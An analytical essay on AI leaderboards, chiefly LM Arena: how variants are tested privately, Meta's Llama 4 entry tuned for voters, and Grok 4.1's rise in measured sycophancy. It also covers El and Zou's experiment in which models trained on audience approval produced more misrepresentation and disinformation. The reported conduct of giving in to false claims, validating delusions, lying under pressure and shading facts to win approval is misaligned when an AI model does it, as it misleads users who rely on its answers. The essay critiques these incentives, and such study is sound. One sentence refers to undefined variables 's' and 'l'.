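LM Arena's visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers, or declare a tie, without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Meta also used for its helpfulness reward, but on a scale familiar from chess. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

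Hiding the models' names gives the votes an advantage over market share as evidence, because brand, price and habit can't influence them. But it also removes much of what competition is supposed to add. Voters choose between answers and don't have to keep using the model they pick, so they never find out whether its manner becomes tiresome or its advice turns out badly.

OpenAI's own tests measure nearly the same thing as LM Arena. The *Journal* reports that OpenAI's internal measure, called the "win rate", comes from side-by-side comparisons like LM Arena's. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI put an anonymous version of it on LM Arena, where people seemed to love it. If the same kind of vote decides both OpenAI's tests and LM Arena's rankings, a rival that wins on LM Arena has shown that its answers are more appealing, but hasn't independently checked whether appeal is the right thing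 to measure.

### Private variants in a public contest

Companies also use LM Arena to choose between their own variants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under false names before putting one forward. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 such variants on the main leaderboard and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

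Singh and colleagues object that a company that enters many variants and publishes only the best score will look better than it is, because part of the winner's lead will be luck. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, that any developer may test variants, and that fresh votes after release soon remove the effect of luck. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the researchers on Singh's paper work for Cohere, which competes on it.

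The size of the lucky lead is easy to estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's win rate is

0.5 / √3,000 ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good variants will on average land about two standard errors too high, which is roughly 13 points. That is close to LMArena's own estimate of 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. It is far below the 100 points for ten variants that Singh and colleagues mention, a figure that comes from a simulation and sits oddly with the 50 points for twenty variants that they give elsewhere.

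Luck is the smaller issue for users, though. If voters really do like some variants more than others, the company will pick the one they like most, and new votes won't undo that choice. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's operators called it "a positive thing" if early testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. They would be right if a vote on a single answer were a good measure of what serves people, but that assumption is in doubt.

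The site also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all its contest data. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% LMArena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that the benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge rather than human voters. But if the result holds for human voters too, competitors can use the same conversations to train their models to please the same people, which would make the models more alike.

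### Meta's special entry

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a variant built for a leaderboard can differ from the product. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model with a score of 1,417, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its contests, which showed the model giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model fell to fifth. The standard version of Maverick later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

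LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Meta had disclosed that the entry was experimental, so the dispute was about how prominently it had done so. Many models' scores are close together, so a drop of 30 places is less serious than it sounds. Even so, Meta's best result in a contest between companies came from a personality made for the voters, which people who downloaded Maverick didn't get.

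The same leaderboard ranked an older model from Alibaba above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company in Anthropic's position can ignore such a ranking if its customers ignore it too, but a company that needs the publicity has good reason to train its models to score well on it.

LM Arena, now called Arena, has tightened its rules since then. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, if a developer tests a model anonymously, the model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. If a developer announces early access on the site and then releases something different, Arena removes the score. Developers may still test several variants anonymously, and Arena sends them the results and the conversations. The new rules make it harder for a company to win with a model it doesn't release, but they don't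 discourage it from selling the variant that won.

### The trial of Grok 4.1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described a process that combined training for personality, a trial on its own users and a public contest. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) says the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models scoring its answers. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI quietly gave early versions to a growing share of users and ran blind comparisons with the model they already had. Users preferred Grok 4.1 64.78% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on LM Arena's scale.

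LM Arena's voters also preferred Grok 4.1. Its two versions, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't, ranked first and second, whereas Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. xAI called its 31-point lead over the best competitor "commanding", although a lead of that size means winning only 54% of contests.

On the day of the release, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that both versions were more sycophantic than Grok 4. In the test, which Anthropic researchers devised, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen (it is hydrogen). Later model cards allow a comparison over time.

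| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a wrong suggestion | 7% | 19% and 23% | 4% and 3% |
| Changes its response to fit the user's opinion | 36% | – | 35% and 38% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Lies under pressure | 43% | 49% and 46% | 27% |

Where a cell has two figures, they are for two configurations of the model.

Both the internal trial and the public contest between companies favoured a model that gave in to users about three times as often as the previous one. GPT-4o's March update had also risen to second place on LM Arena, although Altman later called it too sycophantic. The public contest did not correct the company's own test in either case.

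The cause of Grok 4.1's increased sycophancy is less certain. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model too eager to please. The timing fits, but xAI changed many things at once and hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. The test also covers factual errors rather than praise or support in a quarrel, so users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

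xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published less than five months later, reports lower rates than Grok 4's on the factual test and on delusions, and attributes the lower rate on delusions to better training against sycophancy. Competition evidently didn't force xAI to keep a more sycophantic model.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on an audience's choices and then looked for side effects. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each message was based on facts from a source such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

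A model wrote two messages from the same source. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personal histories, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the message the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Afterwards, a larger OpenAI model compared the messages with their sources and looked for problems.

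These are the results for the second version of the training.

| Model and task | Win rate against its untrained self | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
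| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The new errors were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the source didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. They checked two models for five problems each, and nine of the ten results got worse.

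The percentages in the paper's summary make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, but that was about three extra posts in every hundred. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Deception and success did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts won more readers while their disinformation fell, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers.

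Simulated audiences may have different tastes from people, so El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether buyers noticed the misrepresentation.

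El and Zou present their results as a danger of market competition, but their experiment didn't need a second company. Each model competed against an earlier version of itself, much as a new variant does in an A/B test. A monopolist that trained on its customers' choices could get the same results. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using audience approval as a measure than against rivalry. Rivals do give a company a stronger reason to seek that approval, at least when s is larger than l.

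### Customers who want something else

AI companies don't all compete for the same approval. By December 2025 Anthropic had edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, and Nolan describes it as a particular favourite of software engineers. Engineers soon find out if code doesn't run, even if the model praised their plan, so competing for such customers rewards usefulness more directly than competing for votes does. xAI has also moved in this direction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company pitched Grok 4.5, released in July, more as a tool for coding and agentic tasks than as a consumer chatbot.

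This gives companies different incentives, but it may not make their models' personalities differ much. A buyer who cares about working code has no strong view on how the model should respond to someone who has quarrelled with their sister. The person who pays for a business product often isn't the one who uses it, so employees' ratings could still count for a lot. At best, a company with plenty of business revenue can afford to lose a few consumers by making its model candid.

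Some companies advertise candour. Musk, for example, described Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. Published tests make such slogans easier to check, and companies have begun to adopt their rivals' tests. xAI took its factual test of sycophancy from Anthropic and built its audit for delusions on Petri, Anthropic's public auditing tool. Users can benefit as well as lose when companies adopt one another's measures.

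A shared test gives companies a reason to improve mainly what it covers. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, xAI roughly halved the rate at which its model gave in to false claims. But on xAI's own test, which gives the model the same question from two users with opposite opinions, the response still changed substantially in more than a third of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless tact, but Grok 4.20 adapted to its audience at least as much as Grok 4 did. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports sycophancy rates of 0.04% for Grok 4.6 and 0.01% for Grok 4.5 on a newer internal test of factual questions. If every model scores almost zero on a test, it no longer helps anyone choose between them.

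Public embarrassment can also change how several companies behave at once. After the dispute over Meta's entry, LMArena changed its rules for every developer. Journalists reported the sycophancy figures for Grok 4.1 as soon as xAI published them, and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* compared the model with ChatGPT. When a prompt from a fictional parent asked for help stopping an adult child's gender transition, ChatGPT objected strongly, while Grok was keen to help. One prompt proves little about either model, but the comparison was possible only because two companies had made different choices. It isn't known whether the coverage influenced xAI's later training.

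Advertising could push the companies further apart. The code red, prompted by competition from Google, delayed OpenAI's plans to put ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI later announced the ads, which give it a reason to value long conversations. Anthropic lacks that reason because Claude has no ads. If both companies keep to these plans, researchers will be able to compare how their chatbots' candour changes with and without advertising.
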